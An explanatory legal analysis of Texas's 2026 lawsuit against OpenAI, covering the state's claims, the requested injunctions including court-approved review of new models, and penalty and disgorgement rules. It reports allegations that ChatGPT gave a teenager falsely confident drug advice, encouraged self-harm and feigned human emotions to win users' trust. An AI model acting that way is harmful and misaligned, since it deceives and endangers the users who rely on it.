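# The remedies Texas seeks against OpenAI: a bar on minors, court-approved model reviews and civil penalties

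## The lawsuit and what Texas asks for

On October 23, 2026, Texas sued OpenAI, which makes the chatbot ChatGPT, and its chief executive, Sam Altman. Attorney General Ken Paxton filed the case in the district court of Collin County, north of Dallas. Texas accuses OpenAI of deceiving Texans about how safe ChatGPT is and of breaking a state law protecting children online. It asks for money, as states usually do in consumer protection cases, and for court orders that would change how OpenAI operates in Texas. The orders would require the company to keep everyone under 18 off ChatGPT, change some of the chatbot's answers and how it works, and withhold each new AI model from Texans until an independent evaluator approves it.

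The request for approval is the broadest. A model is the trained system that produces ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI is a frontier developer, one of the few companies that build the most capable general-purpose models. If a judge granted the request, a county-level trial court could block OpenAI from releasing its products to more than 30 million people. The largest question the case raises is whether a state court has that power.

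Texas set out its claims in a petition, the document that opens a civil case in a Texas court. Everything in it is an allegation or a request until a court rules.

### The defendants and the two counts

The 67-page petition names Altman and six OpenAI entities, according to Radar Digital's *Texas sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT risks* (2026). Florida brought a similar suit in June, and the Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) names five OpenAI entities: a foundation, a public benefit corporation and three limited liability companies. OpenAI is a group of linked organisations, so suing all of them lowers the risk that an order will miss the one that runs ChatGPT or releases the models.

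Texas names Altman as a defendant and seeks to hold him personally liable. *Texas sues OpenAI for deceiving consumers about safety, seeks sweeping reforms* (Smalley, 2026) called this "an unusual move". Texas bases the claim on Altman's own decisions and statements, and the petition opens with his 2015 remark that AI would "probably most likely lead to the end of the world" but would produce great companies first.

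The first count rests on the Texas Deceptive Trade Practices Act (DTPA), the state's consumer protection law. Texas alleges that OpenAI failed to warn people of ChatGPT's dangers and offered material unsuitable for children without adequate age checks. It also alleges misrepresentation. Bot Mutiny's blog post *Texas Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over ChatGPT Safety and Minors' Access* (2026) reproduces the petition's claims that ChatGPT "functions unreliably while falsely representing that reliability", encourages self-harm while OpenAI presents it as safe, and poses as having human emotions to win users' trust.

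*Texas AG Wields Consumer Protection Law Against Tech Cos* (Bracewell and Syed, 2026) explains that the attorney general reads the DTPA as letting the state pursue a deceptive practice whether or not any consumer relied on it or was harmed. Under this reading, even an old or obscure public statement can be enough. If a court accepts this interpretation, Texas would not have to prove that ChatGPT caused any particular injury. It could argue instead that OpenAI's actual practice doesn't match its public statements about safety. But the interpretation is the state's own, and OpenAI has every reason to contest it.

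The second count is based on the Securing Children Online through Parental Empowerment (SCOPE) Act, a Texas law that gives certain digital services duties toward minors and their parents. According to Bot Mutiny, Texas alleges that anyone can use ChatGPT for free without an age check, and that the paid version asks for an age but does not verify it. The state also says that OpenAI does not verify who a minor's parent is or give verified parents the tools the Act requires, such as a way to limit the sharing or sale of a child's personal information.

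The SCOPE Act may not cover ChatGPT at all. *Texas’s lawsuit raises credible concerns about OpenAI’s misleading safety claims* (Hetzscholdt, 2026) contains a ChatGPT-written analysis of the petition, which warrants caution because of its source. According to the analysis, most of the Act applies to services on which users interact socially with one another, keep public or semi-public profiles and post content for others to see. A private conversation with a chatbot does not obviously fit that description. This is a question of how to interpret the statute, so a judge could decide it early, without hearing evidence about ChatGPT's effects on people.

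Many of the harms described in the petition are deaths. Sam Nelson, a Texas teenager, died in 2025 after ChatGPT advised him, the state alleges, that he could safely combine the herbal drug kratom with Xanax. Texas also says that Phoenix Ikner, a student at Florida State University, asked ChatGPT questions before a 2025 shooting that killed two people and injured six, and that Jesse Van Rootselaar had extensive conversations with it before killing nine people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. The petition cites lawsuits by Nelson's parents and by a victim's widow for the Nelson and Florida State accounts, so Texas is repeating other plaintiffs' allegations there and would need its own evidence if the case came to depend on them.

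Texas also cites evidence about children in general. A report by Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that rates media and technology for families, found that one in three teenagers use AI chatbots for social interaction and relationships. That figure measures how common this use is, but does not by itself show that it harms teenagers or that OpenAI misled anyone about it.

### The orders and the money

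An injunction is a court order to do or stop doing something, and a defendant who disobeys it faces penalties for contempt of court. Texas wants a temporary injunction while the case runs and a permanent one after judgment. If the temporary injunction included the approval rule, it could keep OpenAI's new models out of Texas before a jury had decided whether the company broke the law.

Texas seeks money mainly through civil penalties and disgorgement. A civil penalty is a sum a defendant pays the state for each violation of a statute, without a criminal conviction. Disgorgement is an order to give up gains from unlawful conduct.

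Press and blog accounts describe the following requests. Bot Mutiny quotes the approval clause directly from the petition, and the other entries are paraphrases.

| Request | What Texas wants | Account |
|---|---|---|
| Bar on minors | OpenAI may not offer ChatGPT to anyone under 18 in Texas | Bot Mutiny |
| Age verification | OpenAI must have adequate means of checking users' ages | Radar Digital |
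| Pre-release approval | No new AI model goes to Texas users until an independent third party, "approved by the Court", has "reviewed its safety guardrails and approved its release" | Bot Mutiny |
| Limits on answers | ChatGPT must stop giving users tips on suicide, eating disorders and how to commit violence | Smalley |
| Limits on design | OpenAI must restrict features that can encourage compulsive use | Radar Digital |
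| Civil penalties | Up to $10,000 for each violation of the DTPA | Bot Mutiny |
| Disgorgement | The defendants must give up gains from the unlawful practices | Radar Digital |
| Legal costs | The defendants must pay the state's attorneys' fees | Bot Mutiny |
| Personal liability | Altman must answer for the violations himself, alongside the companies | Smalley |

The injunction terms are reportedly in paragraphs 208 and 209 of the petition, and there may be more than these five. Klibanoff (2026), in *Ken Paxton sues ChatGPT-maker OpenAI*, listed the bar on minors and the approval rule "among other restrictions".

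"Safety guardrails" in the approval clause means the training, filters and product rules that should stop a model from giving harmful answers. Smalley and Klibanoff both write that a "court-appointed" expert or evaluator would review them, but the quoted wording of the petition is "approved by the Court". A judge would choose an appointed evaluator, whereas OpenAI or the state could propose an evaluator for the court to approve, which would leave the company some influence over who examines its models. Under either wording, a model would need the evaluator's approval as well as a review, so OpenAI could not satisfy the clause by receiving a critical report and ignoring it.

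The reports also differ on the money Texas seeks. Bot Mutiny describes the request as disgorgement of the defendants' "assets", whereas Radar Digital describes a return of gains from illegal practices. The second description is narrower and closer to what disgorgement usually means, but the petition implies a very large sum under either one. In it, Texas says OpenAI's value grew from about $17 billion to over $1.4 trillion in four years, and attributes that growth to "a web of deceit and the exploitation of users". If a court accepted that claim in full, nearly all of the company's value would count as a gain from deception. Texas would first have to show how much of the growth came from false statements about safety and how much from people finding the product useful.

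Texas has asked for a jury trial and says it seeks more than $1,000,000. That figure is a minimum and a poor guide to how much the state hopes to collect, since 101 violations at the top rate of $10,000 each would already exceed it.

### OpenAI's reply

An OpenAI spokesperson said the company works with experts to improve ChatGPT, reduce risks and build more safeguards. According to Smalley, the spokesperson added that governments have an important role in setting safety standards, and that OpenAI wants to work with Texas and other states on policies that "apply to the entire AI industry - not just one company".

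This reply objects to imposing government standards on a single firm, not to the standards themselves. The objection has some force against the approval rule in particular. An injunction binds the defendants, so OpenAI would have to wait for an evaluator before releasing a model in Texas while its competitors released theirs on their own schedules. A legislature could write one rule for all of them. Texas can answer that enforcement always proceeds against one defendant at a time, and that a company that has deceived consumers cannot escape an order because others might deserve one too. This answer works better for the ban on deceptive statements than for a licensing system, which would cover models that do not exist yet.

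Eight other states had sued OpenAI over similar allegations nine days earlier. Radar Digital reports that the company responded by pointing to parental controls and other protections for teenagers, and acknowledged that no safety system is perfect.

### The political setting

Paxton filed the suit eleven days before a U.S. Senate election in which he was the Republican candidate. Elon Musk was helping to pay for his campaign. Musk owns a competing chatbot, Grok, which has drawn criticism for letting users make fake pornographic images from photographs of real people, including children. Klibanoff reported that Texas had taken no action against Musk over Grok, while California's attorney general had opened an investigation.

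Private lawyers represent the state, including Ashley Keller, who has worked on other cases for Paxton's office, and Tony Buzbee, who defended Paxton in his 2023 impeachment proceedings. Paxton often uses private lawyers in his prominent technology cases.

The suit is also part of a longer campaign against technology companies. Klibanoff reported that over the previous year Paxton had used Texas consumer protection law against Roblox, Snapchat, TikTok and Meta, through lawsuits or settlements. The case against Snap, the company behind Snapchat, is the closest in form. Texas brought it in the same county court and under the same two statutes, according to Bloomberg Government's *Snap Hit With Texas AG Suit Over Addictiveness, Teen Safety*. It targeted disappearing messages, endless scrolling and automatic video play, which Texas said could harm young users. The request to limit compulsive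 features in ChatGPT applies the same theory to a chatbot. The approval rule instead concerns the safety of a model before anyone has used it.

### The case in December 2026

News coverage up to early December 2026 mentions no answer from OpenAI, no hearing, no transfer to another court and no ruling. Reporters often don't cover routine county court filings, so the docket may include filings that the press hasn't reported.

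The case could well move to federal court, since defendants in such cases often try to transfer them. Florida has also sued OpenAI and Altman, and a federal judge returned that suit to state court in September, Dickerson (2026) reported in *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*. The Texas petition expressly disclaims any claim under federal law, according to the analysis Hetzscholdt published, which would make a transfer harder in Texas.

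The election has changed who will run the case. Klibanoff (2026) reported in *Nathan Johnson wins Texas attorney general’s office in big upset* that Johnson beat the Republican Mayes Middleton and will be the first Democrat in the post in almost 30 years. Paxton lost the Senate race to James Talarico and conceded, Birenbaum reported for the Texas Tribune. Democrats also won the governorship and every other statewide office on the ballot, according to *Democrats seize power in Texas, ending decades of GOP dominance* (Klibanoff and Mahajan, 2026).

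Johnson takes over as attorney general in January 2027. The plaintiff is the state, not Paxton, so the suit continues unless Johnson ends it. He could pursue every request in the petition, drop the approval rule and keep the claims for money, negotiate a settlement in which OpenAI accepts some form of outside review, or withdraw the suit. His plans for the case are not yet known.

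## What a Texas court may order under consumer protection law

For the first count, a judge's power to issue orders comes mainly from section 17.47 of the Business and Commerce Code, the part of the DTPA on lawsuits by the state. The legislature enacted the section in 1973 and last amended it in 2019, before ChatGPT existed. It has no wording on software, safety reviews or outside evaluators, so Texas must justify its requests under general terms about stopping deception.

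### The power in section 17.47

The statute, reprinted in Justia's *Section 17.47. Restraining Orders* (2025), lets the attorney general's consumer protection division sue if it has "reason to believe" that a person is breaking the Deceptive Trade Practices Act, has broken it or is about to, and that a lawsuit would serve the public interest. The division must normally contact the person at least seven days before suing and describe the alleged conduct in general terms. It can skip this step if it sees a risk of destroyed records, evasion or immediate harm. Stopping the conduct after the warning does not end the case, so OpenAI could still face an injunction even if it fixed every fault alleged in the petition.

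Those conditions only allow Texas to file suit; to win a final order, it has to prove a violation. Section 17.46 of the Texas Legislature's *Business and Commerce Code* forbids "false, misleading, or deceptive acts or practices" in trade or commerce and gives 34 examples. Three of them fit the case against OpenAI: claiming that a service has qualities or benefits it lacks, claiming that it meets a standard it doesn't meet, and hiding known facts to draw a consumer into a transaction. The list is open-ended, but every violation of section 17.46 has to involve deception. Unlike the equivalent federal law, the section has no clause forbidding "unfair" practices, which can cover a harmful product even if nobody lied about it.

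Once the state makes its case, the court may issue injunctions "to restrain and prevent violations". A private plaintiff who wants a temporary order in Texas must post a bond to cover the defendant's losses if the order turns out to be wrong, but the state doesn't have to. If a court blocked a new OpenAI model for months and Texas then lost at trial, OpenAI would have no bond to claim against.

Under section 17.47, the court's additional orders can cover only money and property. A judge can order compensation for identifiable people or the return of what a defendant took from them unlawfully. If a defendant hasn't paid three months after a restitution order becomes final, the judge can appoint a receiver, an outsider who takes control of assets. The receiver is the only outside official mentioned in the section. Texas therefore has to rely on the words "restrain and prevent" as the legal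 basis for the evaluator and the limits on ChatGPT's answers and design.

The judge who issues an injunction keeps jurisdiction over the case and can punish breaches with civil penalties, capped at $50,000. When deciding whether a breach occurred, the judge must consider whether the defendant maintained "procedures reasonably adapted to insure compliance". This requirement could help OpenAI a good deal, because nobody can predict a chatbot's answers exactly.

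### Temporary and permanent orders

Besides the temporary and permanent injunctions it seeks in its petition, Texas could ask for a temporary restraining order. Such an order lasts days or weeks, and a judge can issue it without hearing from the defendant. A temporary injunction requires a hearing with evidence.

To get a permanent injunction, Texas must prove at trial that OpenAI broke the law. A jury would settle the disputed facts, and the judge would then decide what to forbid. To get a temporary injunction, Texas only has to show that it is likely to win, while an ordinary plaintiff must also show that it would suffer irreparable harm before trial.

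Texas says this last requirement does not apply to the state. Its lawyers took that position in June 2026 in a DTPA case against Discord, a chat service popular with teenagers, according to MLex's *Texas argues for lower injunction standard against Discord on safety settings* (2026). The argument has some support in section 17.47, which refers to violations and makes irreparable harm relevant only to the seven-day warning. If a judge accepted the argument in the OpenAI case, evidence of probable deception could be enough for the judge to order changes to ChatGPT that would last a year or more before trial.

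But a judge who finds that the state is likely to win can't treat its claims as proven. In *In re Powered by People and Robert Francis O'Rourke* (2025), three judges of the Fifteenth Court of Appeals stayed a restraining order that Paxton had won under section 17.47. The state had accused O'Rourke, a former Democratic congressman, of deceiving donors by raising political money for the personal expenses of legislators who had left Texas to block a vote. The trial judge issued an order on the day Texas sued, when the only document attached to the state's pleading was a proclamation by the governor, and replaced it with a broader one a week later. In both orders, the judge declared as fact that the fundraising was deceptive.

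The appeals judges objected that the trial court had decided the whole dispute before hearing the evidence. They also faulted its order for giving conclusory reasons without stating the facts behind them. Their ruling was provisional and concerned political speech, which courts protect more strongly than advertising. It still matters to OpenAI because the Fifteenth Court hears most civil appeals involving the state and would probably hear one from Collin County.

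Part of the ruling favours Texas. O'Rourke argued that the trial court had no power over the case because the DTPA doesn't cover political donations. The appeals judges rejected this argument at this early stage. If the state fails to meet the DTPA's requirements, it loses on the merits, but the court still has jurisdiction. OpenAI would likely fail too if it argued that a Texas court can't hear a DTPA case about a chatbot.

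### Authority, fit and wording

The statute must authorise any order against OpenAI, and the order's terms must fit the violation Texas proves and be specific enough to obey.

The court's authority depends on what the DTPA covers. The state can clearly act for people who pay for ChatGPT, but many Texans use the free version. The DTPA defines a consumer as someone who seeks or acquires goods or services "by purchase or lease", and the Fifteenth Court of Appeals doubted that political donors met this definition. OpenAI could argue that free users don't meet it either. Texas can reply that section 17.46 covers deception in "any trade or commerce" and that the state does not sue as a consumer. Texas has already tested this reading against Epic Systems, which makes software for hospitals. Bracewell and Syed point out that the state's December 2025 petition in that case includes a DTPA claim but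 never mentions "consumers".

Fit is how closely the remedy matches the wrong. Section 17.47 lets the state sue to restrain "such method, act, or practice", meaning the one it complains of. The word "prevent" allows an order to reach somewhat beyond that practice. If a company lied about one painkiller, a judge could reasonably forbid the same lie about its other painkillers. An order to change the painkiller's formula would be harder to defend, because the company could end the deception by telling the truth about the existing one. OpenAI could use the same argument against nearly every order that would change ChatGPT itself.

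Texas Rule of Civil Procedure 683 requires an injunction to give the reasons for issuing it, be specific in its terms and describe in reasonable detail what it forbids, without relying on the petition to explain it. The Fifteenth Court, citing earlier Texas cases, noted that a restraining order that fails the procedural requirements is void. The rule protects defendants, who risk punishment for disobeying an injunction and need to know in advance what would violate it.

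A court can strike down an order for vague wording even where the defendant may have done wrong, as the federal case *LabMD v. FTC* shows. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, accused the medical testing company LabMD of an unfair practice because it protected personal data so poorly. An administrative law judge dismissed the complaint, but the FTC's commissioners reversed that decision. They ordered LabMD to establish and maintain a reasonable, comprehensive security programme, according to Ropes & Gray's *Eleventh Circuit Vacates FTC Cybersecurity Order Against LabMD* (2018), an account by the company's own lawyers.

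In June 2018 the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Alabama, Florida and Georgia, threw out the order even though it assumed for the sake of argument that LabMD's negligence was an unfair practice, according to Justia's *LabMD, Inc. v. Federal Trade Commission* (2018). The judges wrote that the order required a complete overhaul but said "precious little about how this is to be accomplished", as quoted in Bloomberg Law's *In Bellwether Data Security Case, 11th Cir. Rejects FTC Order* (2018).

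The Eleventh Circuit considered what would happen if the FTC later accused LabMD of violating its order. The agency would need clear and convincing evidence of a violation, and the Washington Legal Foundation (2018), a free-market legal group, explains that the court thought "reasonableness" too vague for such proof. If the FTC's expert called a precaution essential and LabMD's expert called it unnecessary, the order would give the judge no way to choose between them. If the judge picked one anyway, the parties would return to dispute the next precaution, and the judge would end up "managing LabMD's business", as the Eleventh Circuit put it in aaphrase quoted in Mondaq's *11th Circuit Sides With LabMD in Challenge to FTC Data Security Enforcement*.

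OpenAI can cite *LabMD*, although the decision does not bind a Texas judge and concerned unfairness rather than deception. Under Section 17.46, Texas courts deciding what is deceptive must follow federal interpretations of the FTC Act where possible, and they may consider decisions from other jurisdictions. An order to give ChatGPT "adequate" safeguards would be vague in the same way as the order to LabMD.

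### False claims about safety and feelings

A ban on a false advertisement is the easiest order to grant. If Texas proves that OpenAI falsely advertised ChatGPT as safe for teenagers, the court has authority to forbid the claim, because the DTPA lists misdescribing a service as an example of deception. The ban would cover exactly the conduct the state proved, and the order could quote the sentence that OpenAI must stop using. OpenAI could obey by not running the advertisement, and any breach would leave a copy as evidence.

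An order against "false claims of safety" would merely repeat the statute, and OpenAI would have to guess whether it could call a product "our safest model yet". Bracewell and Syed warn that calling technology "safe" could create liability even if companies meant to describe their policies or priorities. A better order would list the forbidden claims, or forbid OpenAI to say that ChatGPT prevents a specific harm unless it has test results to support the claim.

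Claims about feelings are harder, since many of them come from ChatGPT itself. A judge could treat an OpenAI advertisement for a chatbot that cares about its users like any other false claim, but no employee writes or approves the sentence when ChatGPT tells a lonely user that it missed them. Texas can argue that the statement is still OpenAI's own, because OpenAI trained the model to talk this way and profits when users come back.

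Even if a judge agreed, a ban on every expression of feeling would prohibit a lot of harmless text, including fiction and role-play that users request and ordinary politeness such as "I'm sorry to hear that." A fixed notice telling users that they are talking to software without human emotions would be a better remedy because it would directly correct the alleged deception. Ordinary program code could also display the notice every time, whatever the model writes.

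### Harmful answers

Under the Texas Deceptive Trade Practices Act (DTPA), a court can't prohibit a chatbot from giving tips on suicide, eating disorders or violence just because few people would defend such answers.

Consumer protection law gives a court less clear authority over dangerous answers because they aren't necessarily deceptive. Accurate instructions for hurting someone are harmful because they are accurate. Texas addresses this by tying the harm to an allegation that OpenAI falsely promised safety. The violation is then the promise, which weakens the fit between the violation and the remedies Texas seeks. OpenAI could stop deceiving people by making ChatGPT safer or by admitting plainly that it sometimes gives dangerous answers. An order that allows only the first option regulates the product as well as the deception.

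Texas has a good argument that warnings aren't enough when ChatGPT's answer was false. It alleges that ChatGPT told Sam Nelson he could safely combine kratom with Xanax. A warning somewhere on the website that ChatGPT makes mistakes would do little for a teenager who has just received specific, confident and wrong advice about drugs. A judge could conclude that general warnings don't cure this kind of deception and that OpenAI has to change how ChatGPT answers such questions.

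The order would still be hard to write. A ban on "tips on suicide" would have to allow answers to a parent asking which medicines to lock away, a nurse asking about overdoses and a novelist working on a death scene. All three may ask in the same words. The order would have to be clear enough for OpenAI to know which answers break it and for a judge to tell afterwards whether one did.

An absolute ban on harmful answers would also be technically difficult to comply with. A language model writes its answer in small pieces. It gives every possible next piece a probability, and the system usually picks one partly at random, so the same question can produce different answers. Training makes harmful answers unlikely and filters catch some of the rest, but people can phrase a request in endless ways and OpenAI can't test them all. The company has acknowledged that no safety system is perfect.

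Even rare failures would break an absolute ban, because ChatGPT handles so many messages. If, hypothetically, Texans sent it ten million messages a day and its safeguards failed once in every ten million, it would break the ban about once a day. OpenAI could be certain of obeying such an order only by switching ChatGPT off in Texas.

Section 17.47 softens this a little by requiring the judge to consider OpenAI's compliance procedures before finding a breach, so one bad answer might not count against a company with good filters and regular testing. But the main question at each hearing would then be whether the procedures were "reasonably adapted" to the task, and the experts would disagree, much as they would have over LabMD's security.

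The more promising approach is to order OpenAI to do specific things. A judge could require it to run a filter that looks for signs of suicidal intent and shows a crisis line number when it finds them, or to run monthly tests on a fixed set of questions with a maximum failure rate. OpenAI could follow either order, and Texas could check that it had. But someone would have to choose the questions and the rate, and the DTPA sets no standard for deciding whether one failure in a thousand is acceptable. Texas would need expert evidence for each number in the order, and each one would bring the judge closer to running ChatGPT's safety programme.

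### Features that encourage compulsive use

The request to restrict compulsive features faces the same problem of authority, and Texas has already tried one answer in its case against Snap. It alleged that the company deceived consumers about the damage its addictive features can do to young users, according to Bloomberg Government. The alleged deception was Snap's failure to tell people what it should have about the features. The DTPA's examples of deception include withholding known information about a service to get a consumer to buy it. If OpenAI's internal research showed that a feature made users dependent and the company did not disclose it, Texas would have a conventional claim.

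The natural remedy for hiding a fact is an order to disclose it. To have the feature removed, Texas would have to show that a warning wouldn't work. This is plausible for children, since a warning label gives them little protection against a product designed to hold their attention. It would be much harder to show for adults who have read the warning and want to carry on.

An order against "features that encourage compulsive use" would also be too vague. Remembering past conversations might encourage a lonely person to talk to ChatGPT all night, but it also saves an accountant from explaining the same spreadsheet twice. The court would have to name features and say what OpenAI must do with them, such as send no notifications inviting a user back to a conversation, or show a reminder to take a break after an hour. OpenAI can apply product settings like these more reliably than it can control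 each answer, so if Texas proves its claims, orders about settings should be easier to defend than orders about answers.

### Early requests against Kenvue and Discord

Texas judges have recently handled two similar requests for early relief, and the results were mixed.

On October 28, 2025, Paxton sued Kenvue, which makes the painkiller Tylenol, and its former parent company, Johnson & Johnson. He claimed they had concealed a risk of autism in children whose mothers took Tylenol during pregnancy. Ashley Keller, who now represents Texas against OpenAI, handled the case. The state soon asked for a temporary restraining order to stop Kenvue from marketing Tylenol as safe for pregnant women and from paying a dividend of about $400 million (Bloomberg Law, *Texas Asks Court to Halt Kenvue Tylenol Marketing, Dividend*, 2025). The state's own lawyers called stopping the dividend an "extraordinary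 request", according to Klibanoff's *Judge denies Paxton request to block Tylenol maker from paying shareholders* (2025).

Judge LeAnn Rafferty of Panola County refused both requests after a hearing on November 14. Bloomberg Law's *Judge Denies Texas Bid for Bar on Tylenol Marketing in State* (2025) reported that experts see no clear connection between the drug and autism. Particle News' *Texas Judge Refuses to Halt Kenvue Dividend and Marketing in Tylenol Lawsuit* reported that the judge's written order gave no reasons. Lawyers for both sides said the judge found no jurisdiction over the dividend because Kenvue is a Delaware corporation with headquarters in New Jersey. That would not explain the refusal to restrict marketing inside Texas.

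Texas failed to get a quick order on its marketing request, although a ban on a particular safety claim is, in form, the easiest kind of order. An unexplained ruling by one trial judge has little weight as precedent, but Texas faces a similar problem with the claim that ChatGPT is safe. Someone must show that a statement is false before a court can easily forbid it, and both the meaning of "safe" and the frequency of harm are open to dispute.

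The case continued after the refusal, and in February 2026 a Texas court rejected Kenvue's attempt to have the suit dismissed, according to *Kenvue Can't Duck Texas AG's Tylenol Autism Suit* (Field, 2026). Paxton also won an early order in a separate suit over claims that Johnson & Johnson had let its Texas business registration lapse and that Kenvue had never registered. He called the order a "major win", according to Bloomberg Law's *Tylenol Maker Lacks Texas Business Registration, Judge Says*. A judge can check the state's records to settle whether a company has registered, which is far easier than deciding whether a drug causes autism.

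The Discord case is closer to the OpenAI case because Texas filed it in Collin County and relied on the same two statutes. A judge granted a restraining order on the day of filing, May 22, 2026, without hearing from Discord, according to National Law Review's *Texas AG Secures Temporary Restraining Order Against Discord* (2026). Two weeks later, Bloomberg Law's *Restraining Order Against Discord in Safety Case Lifted for Now* (2026) reported that the court had lifted the order.

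In July, Texas and Discord agreed on a temporary injunction. Texas Policy Research's *Texas Secures Discord Injunction as Child Safety Debate Grows* stresses that it did not decide whether Discord broke the law. State AG Report's *AG Paxton Secures Court Order on Discord Child Protection Measures* says Discord had 90 days to give Texas children the default safety settings and age checks it already provided in the United Kingdom. This avoids the vagueness problem in *LabMD*, since Discord could look at its own British service to see what the order required.

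Texas could take the same approach with OpenAI and ask for protections the company already runs elsewhere. It could not do this for the approval rule unless OpenAI already gives an outside evaluator the power to block a release. The Discord injunction also does not show that a judge would impose such terms on a company that fought them. News reports from the first days after Texas sued OpenAI mention no restraining order like the one the state won against Discord on the day it sued that company.

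### The AI law that Texas did not use

The two counts against OpenAI don't rely on the Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, the state's law written specifically for AI. The act took effect on January 1, 2026 as chapter 552 of the Business and Commerce Code (Texas Legislature, *Chapter 552. Artificial Intelligence Protection*, 2025).

The chapter covers much of the harm alleged in the petition. It bars anyone from developing or deploying an AI system in a way that "intentionally aims to incite or encourage" suicide or other self-harm, violence against others, or crime. Other sections ban systems intended to discriminate unlawfully and systems built solely to produce child sexual abuse material. Only the attorney general may enforce these bans in court, and the enforcement rules are much more favorable to companies than the DTPA's.

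| | DTPA, sections 17.46 and 17.47 | Chapter 552 |
|---|---|---|
| What Texas must prove about harmful answers | They are part of a false, misleading or deceptive practice | The company intentionally aimed to encourage self-harm, violence or crime |
| Warning before a suit | Contact seven days ahead, with exceptions | Written notice 60 days ahead |
| If the company fixes the problem in that time | Texas can still sue | Texas can't sue, if the company documents the fix and changes its policies |
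| What an injunction may do | "Restrain and prevent violations" | Stop "further violation of this chapter" |
| Systems not yet deployed | No specific rule | No civil penalty |

The intent requirement is probably the largest obstacle. The petition describes a company that rushed out a product despite knowing the dangers, which is careless or worse, but differs from building a chatbot in order to encourage suicide. Chapter 552 also presumes that a company used reasonable care unless the state shows otherwise. A company isn't liable if someone else misuses its system, or if it discovers the violation through its own testing. These rules would have given OpenAI several defences that the DTPA doesn't offer.

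*Texas Targets Big Tech With Wave of Suits and Investigations* (2026), by the law firm Crowell & Moring, describes Paxton's suits against technology companies as "regulation through enforcement." The OpenAI case fits this description especially well, because the legislature had recently decided how Texas should regulate AI without including anything like the approval rule. Chapter 552 does not require a developer to show a model to anyone before releasing it. The attorney general can demand information about a system, including its known limitations and safeguards, but only after receiving a complaint.

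OpenAI can argue that a judge who used the DTPA, a general law from 1973, to require approval in advance would be giving the attorney general a power that the legislature withheld. When lawmakers considered AI systems that encourage suicide and violence, they chose penalties after the event, with 60 days to put things right, and they ruled out penalties for systems that nobody has deployed. The Fifteenth Court of Appeals was receptive to this sort of argument in the O'Rourke case. It quoted an earlier opinion that "A statute's silence can be significant" and noted that nobody had cited any use of the DTPA against political speech in half a century.

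Texas can reasonably answer that Chapter 552 doesn't repeal the DTPA or make itself the only law on AI, and that a company that deceives its customers should not get special treatment because its product is a chatbot. The legislature declined to make every developer seek approval, but it did not consider what a court should order once the state proves that a particular developer lied about safety. Chapter 552 also forbids developing certain systems, not just deploying them, and its protection for undeployed systems covers penalties but doesn't mention injunctions. So the legislature did not entirely exempt unreleased models from court orders.

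The legislature's choice therefore weighs against the approval rule without forbidding it, and it matters most where the DTPA's support for a remedy is already weak. The DTPA plainly authorises a ban on false advertising, so a court could order one without relying on chapter 552. The approval rule rests on one word in the DTPA, "prevent", and would cover models that OpenAI has not yet built or described. A judge who wanted some outside review could order a narrower one, requiring OpenAI to have its safety claims about a new model tested before it advertises them in Texas. This would tie the review to deception and leave OpenAI free to release the model without the claims.

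## Civil penalties, repayment and Altman's personal liability

Texas has a stronger legal basis for its money claims than for the approval rule, because section 17.47 expressly provides for civil penalties and repayment. Nobody can predict the amount. The same false statements could cost OpenAI less than a million dollars or more than the company is worth, depending on how the court counts violations.

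Besides the civil penalties and disgorgement that Texas wants, the DTPA allows restitution, which returns money to the people who lost it. Restitution is based on their losses, while disgorgement is based on the defendant's gains, even if nobody lost that much. Suppose a company uses a false claim to sell $20 subscriptions, and the growth in subscribers lets it sell new shares for an extra $1 billion. Restitution would cover the subscriptions, while disgorgement might reach the $1 billion.

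### The penalty provisions

The DTPA allows the "trier of fact", which is the jury if there is one, to award the state "not more than $10,000 per violation". Texas has asked for a jury, so jurors may set the penalty as well as decide whether OpenAI deceived anyone. The statute has no minimum penalty, and the penalty clause doesn't require proof that the defendant meant to break the law.

The penalty can rise by up to $250,000 if the practice was "calculated to acquire or deprive money or other property" from a consumer aged 65 or over. The words "per violation" follow the $10,000 figure but not the $250,000 one, so a defendant could argue that the extra amount applies only once. This may not matter much here, because the harms that Texas emphasises mostly involve young people and the state would have to show that OpenAI aimed to get older people's money.

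Jurors must consider six things when they set a penalty:

- how serious the violation was, including its extent
- the defendant's earlier violations
- the amount needed to deter future violations
- the economic effect on the defendant
- whether the defendant knew the practice was illegal
- anything else that justice requires

The deterrence factor favours a large penalty against a company as big as OpenAI, and the penalty's economic effect on the company gives it little reason to ask for a smaller one. The knowledge factor will depend on internal documents. If OpenAI's staff warned managers that a safety claim was false and the company kept making it, Texas could ask for a penalty near the maximum.

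The "over $1,000,000" that Bot Mutiny quotes from the petition is a pleading category. Texas Rule of Civil Procedure 47 requires plaintiffs to state which of several brackets their claim falls into, and this is the highest. It covers a claim for $2 million as well as one for $200 billion.

Disobeying the court could cost OpenAI less than deceiving consumers, because penalties for breaking an injunction are capped at $50,000 and penalties for deception have no such cap. The state can seek more penalties for later breaches, but the same cap applies again. If a judge granted the approval rule and OpenAI released an unapproved model anyway, a $50,000 penalty would be trivial for the company. The judge could also punish OpenAI for contempt, but Texas law limits the fine to $500. The law also allows up to six months in jail, which is a serious threat to an executive but not to a company.

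### Restitution and disgorgement

Section 17.47 limits compensation for consumers' damages to the two years before the state sued, a period that began in October 2024.

Paying subscribers would be easy to identify from OpenAI's billing records. If, hypothetically, one million Texans had each paid $20 a month for those two years, the total would be $480 million. OpenAI would reply that most subscribers got a service they wanted and kept using, so they lost much less than the full fee. People who used the free version have no fees to recover.

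Restitution probably wouldn't help the families of people who died. Section 17.49 excludes claims for bodily injury, death and mental anguish from the DTPA, with exceptions for some private lawsuits. Families would have to file their own lawsuits to seek compensation, as Sam Nelson's parents have done.

Section 17.47 does not mention "disgorgement." Its closest wording is the power to "restore" money, which OpenAI can argue means returning it to whoever paid it. The growth in OpenAI's value, which Texas attributes to deceit, does not fit that reading because it reflects what investors think the company is worth, not money that Texas consumers paid. Most of that growth also belongs to shareholders, so OpenAI does not have that much money to return.

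A federal decision supports this narrow reading. In *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021), the US Supreme Court held unanimously that a law allowing the FTC to seek injunctions did not allow it to recover money. Texas has a stronger statute than the FTC had, because the DTPA mentions returning money. But a judge who followed the reasoning in *AMG* would hesitate to add a remedy that the legislature left out.

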